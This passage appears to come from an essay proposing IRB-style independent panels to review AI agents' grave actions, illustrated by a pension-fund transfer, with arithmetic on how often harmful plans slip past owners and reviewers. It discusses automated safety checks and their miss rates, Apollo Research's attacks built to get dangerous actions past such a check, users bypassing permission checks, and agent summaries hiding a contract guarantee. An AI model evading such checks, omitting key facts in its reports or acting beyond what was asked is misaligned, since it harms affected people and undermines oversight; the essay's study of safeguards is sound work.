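| Type of action | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Paying the usual monthly contribution | It passes under standing rules that the owner has accepted, and a reviewer later inspects a sample |
| Unusual | Paying three times the usual contribution | One reviewer checks it within a day and either clears it or refers it to the panel |
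| Grave or irreversible | Moving the whole fund | A panel examines the plan and can clear it, require changes or refuse it |

Like an IRB member who conducts expedited review, the single reviewer can't refuse a plan alone. The panel consists of a pensions lawyer, an actuary (a specialist in calculating financial risks) and someone the employees have chosen. None of them works for the firm or the agent's developer. They read the old contract, find the guarantee, and require the agent to leave the nine older employees where they are. The owner then decides whether the smaller saving is still worth the trouble. She can refuse a plan the panel has cleared, and the panel can't approve one on her behalf.

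The standing rules must count small actions as a total, or the agent could move one per cent of the fund each week without the panel ever reviewing it. The panel's clearance should also cover only the plan it saw, so the agent has to stop and report back if the new provider changes its terms. In the Gelsinger and Rennes trials, many of the worst failures happened after approval.

Somebody also has to enforce the panel's decision. The old pension provider is well placed to do this because it could refuse to release the money without the panel's clearance. If only the agent's software enforced the decision, the owner could get around it by switching to another agent.

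### The chance that a harmful plan gets through

Let *p₁* be the chance that the principal approves a harmful plan, and *p₂* the chance that the reviewer then misses the harm as well. The chance that the plan gets through is:

p₁ × p₂

Suppose the owner would approve 80 per cent of harmful plans and the panel would miss 30 per cent of those. Then 24 per cent of harmful plans (0.8 × 0.3) would get through, compared with 80 per cent if the owner reviewed them alone. If the panel read only the agent's summary, it would tend to make the same mistakes as the owner. If it therefore missed 70 per cent of the harmful plans she approved, 56 per cent of all harmful plans would get through.

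If the panel relied on the summary, training the owner to catch half of all harmful plans would lower the share that both miss only to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Giving the panel the original contract would help more, even without training the owner.

Anthropic's experiment gives both values for one kind of danger. The testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so *p₁* was 0.86. The automated check missed 110 of those 910, so *p₂* was 0.12. Human approval and the check together would have let through about 10 per cent of the commands. The check alone missed 116, so adding human approval would have stopped only six more. But these commands were clearly dangerous, so the figures are a poor guide to cases like a pension plan whose fault is a phrase near the bottom of a summary.

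A harmful plan can also bypass both safeguards if the rules wrongly class it as routine. If this happened to 14 per cent of grave plans, as in Yan's test of tools, the chance of harm getting through would rise from 0.24 to 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.24, or about 0.35.

The panel will stop some harmful plans, but it will also refuse some good ones. Suppose 20 plans in every 1,000 are harmful, the owner approves 16 of them, and the panel stops about 11 of those. If the panel also wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the 980 harmless plans, it blocks 49. For the review to be worthwhile, the average harm prevented must then be more than four times the average loss from refusing a good plan, even before counting the panel's fees. That seems likely when a mistake would permanently cut someone's pension, but not when an agent is booking a hotel room that the user can cancel.

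### Volume and speed

Ethics review in New South Wales took 77 days on average, which is too long to hold up an AI agent's routine actions, such as answering an email. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) report that traditional institutional review boards already struggle to keep up with AI in medicine, and propose matching the amount of review to a project's stage and its potential effect on people.

Sorting actions this way greatly reduces the work. Suppose the firm's agent takes 12,000 actions a year, of which 11,900 are routine, 99 need ten minutes of one reviewer's time, and one needs two hours from each of three panel members. The total is about 22.5 hours a year, not counting the samples of routine actions. A single firm could manage this, but a million such firms would need about 12,500 full-time reviewers, each working 1,800 hours a year. They would spend nearly three-quarters of their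 time on the quick reviews, so automated checks could save the most time there.

Some requests for approval are also unnecessary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's finding that using a sandbox cut these requests by 84 per cent. A sandbox is a closed-off area of a computer where an agent can act freely without affecting anything outside. A pension transfer can't happen in a sandbox, but the agent could draft and test its plan in one.

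The volume of approval requests could also weaken the rules over time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that an agent could learn from the user's behaviour and stop asking for approval of web searches, for example, if the user always approves them. This is sensible for searches, but if people approve 97 per cent of everything, an agent that learned from them would soon stop asking about many other actions too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An independent reviewer should therefore decide which actions count as routine, based on what has gone wrong before.

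A few serious actions can't wait a day. An agent that detects a thief emptying the firm's bank account should freeze the account at once. The Common Rule lets researchers depart from an approved protocol to remove an immediate hazard, and the rules for agents could similarly permit emergency steps that the owner can reverse, with a review afterwards.

### Reviewers who can't understand the plan either

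If the reviewers understand a plan no better than the principal does, *p₂* will be close to 1 and their clearance worth very little. This is less of a problem for pensions, because lawyers and actuaries already know how to check them. It is worse when an agent proposes something new, such as a scientific experiment, and even specialists disagree about its merits.

One possible solution is to use AI models as reviewers. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored them again. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a clear preference. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers.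 Random guessing would score 50 per cent. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points.

Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A panel that relied on such a model to choose between research plans might do no better than choosing at random.

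But the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which of the proposals would have led to better research. The experts found the task difficult. Their estimated agreement was 53 per cent before discussion, and 68 per cent for the scores they felt strongly confident about afterwards. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. A real panel would take longer, but it would probably also disagree with other panels, as IRBs do with each other.

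AI models are much better at recognising some dangers than at judging whether an idea is worthwhile. Anthropic's check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in its experiment. In the pension case, a model could compare the agent's summary with the old contract and flag the missing guarantee. The panel could then decide whether the saving justified losing the guarantee.

People would need to supervise the models even for checks like this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

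Reviewers can make a plan safer without understanding every part of it. The committee for the TGN1412 trial could have asked for a delay between dosing one volunteer and the next without understanding the antibody. A pension panel could likewise ask why the agent can't move one employee's savings first and wait a month. The panel can refuse any plan that the agent can't justify in terms specialists can check, but it will then lose some good plans that nobody understood. There is no direct evidence yet on how often a panel of specialists would catch a harmful plan written by an AI agent.

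### Dependence on the developer

A panel may depend on the agent's developer for records of the agent's actions, an explanation of them, and perhaps the panel's fees. One company can also control both a safeguard and the evidence for it. Anthropic, for example, makes Claude Code, designed its automated check, ran the experiment that compared the check with human approval, and published the result.

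Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The difference is open to more than one interpretation because the company didn't assign users to the two groups at random, so their work may have differed, and because an AI model graded the harm.

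Anthropic also brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to design attacks that would get dangerous actions past the check. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo then tried again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets of attacks, the share that the check missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This is a better test than one the developer runs alone, although Anthropic still arranged the work and reported the results. The test also covered the system as a whole, so it didn't show whether the owner should move her firm's pension fund.

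A public body should assign plans to the panels, because if developers chose and paid them, they would have the same reason to please their customers as commercial IRBs do. The panel should get the contract directly from the pension provider, and any AI model it uses should come from a company other than the agent's developer. Using another company's model would not guarantee independence, because models from different companies may still make similar mistakes.

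Another weakness is that users can turn the automated check off. Anthropic designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code to an outside address, but a user can still do this by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the permission checks bypassed. This freedom is reasonable for programmers who risk only their own files. However, neither the researcher nor the volunteers can waive an ethics committee's decision, and the firm's employees would need the same protection. A law could require review before anyone gives up a pension guarantee, whether an AI agent or a person proposed it.

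### Principals who relax because someone else checks

An owner who knows that a panel will examine the plan may stop reading it. In the pension example this would do little damage. If she approved every harmful plan instead of 80 per cent of them, the chance of a harmful plan getting through would rise from 0.24 to 0.3, which is still far below the 0.8 chance without a panel.

The danger is greater when a careful owner relies on a weak panel. Suppose another owner would approve 50 per cent of harmful plans on her own, but 90 per cent if she expected a panel to catch her mistakes. If the panel reads only the agent's summary and misses 70 per cent of the harmful plans she approves, 63 per cent will go ahead (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63), so she and her employees would be safer without the panel. The panel may also be less careful because it assumes the owner knows her own firm.

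Yan's experiment gives slight evidence of this effect. People with an AI check approved 46.1 per cent of the out-of-scope actions that reached them, compared with 40.3 per cent for people who decided everything themselves, but the difference could easily be chance. Those who had written their own rules approved many more, perhaps because they felt protected, but their rules affected which requests they saw, so the groups aren't fully comparable. None of the participants had an independent human reviewer checking their decisions.

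Layered review could also make principals more careful by sparing them most routine requests. Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands more often before they had seen 50 prompts than afterwards. An owner may think harder about one serious question a month than about each of 30 questions a day.

The procedure can discourage the owner and the panel from relying on each other. The owner could give her decision before hearing the panel's, and name the people who would lose under the plan. The panel could make its decision without knowing hers. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating the people who review AI-written code and taking a second look when one person approves a long run of it. Both measures would suit panels. A regulator could also covertly submit harmful plans as tests, much as GAO's investigators sent IRBs a fictitious device.

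An experiment could measure how much less careful people are when they expect a second check. Researchers could give business owners simulated plans, some of them harmful, and tell a random half of the owners that a panel would check their decisions. Comparing the two groups would show how *p₁* changes. Real panels would then review the plans the owners had approved. Some panels would receive only the agent's summary and others the original documents, which would give *p₂* for each. Yan paid participants $10 for about 11 minutes, so the owners' part need not be expensive. Most of the money would pay for the lawyers' and actuaries' time.
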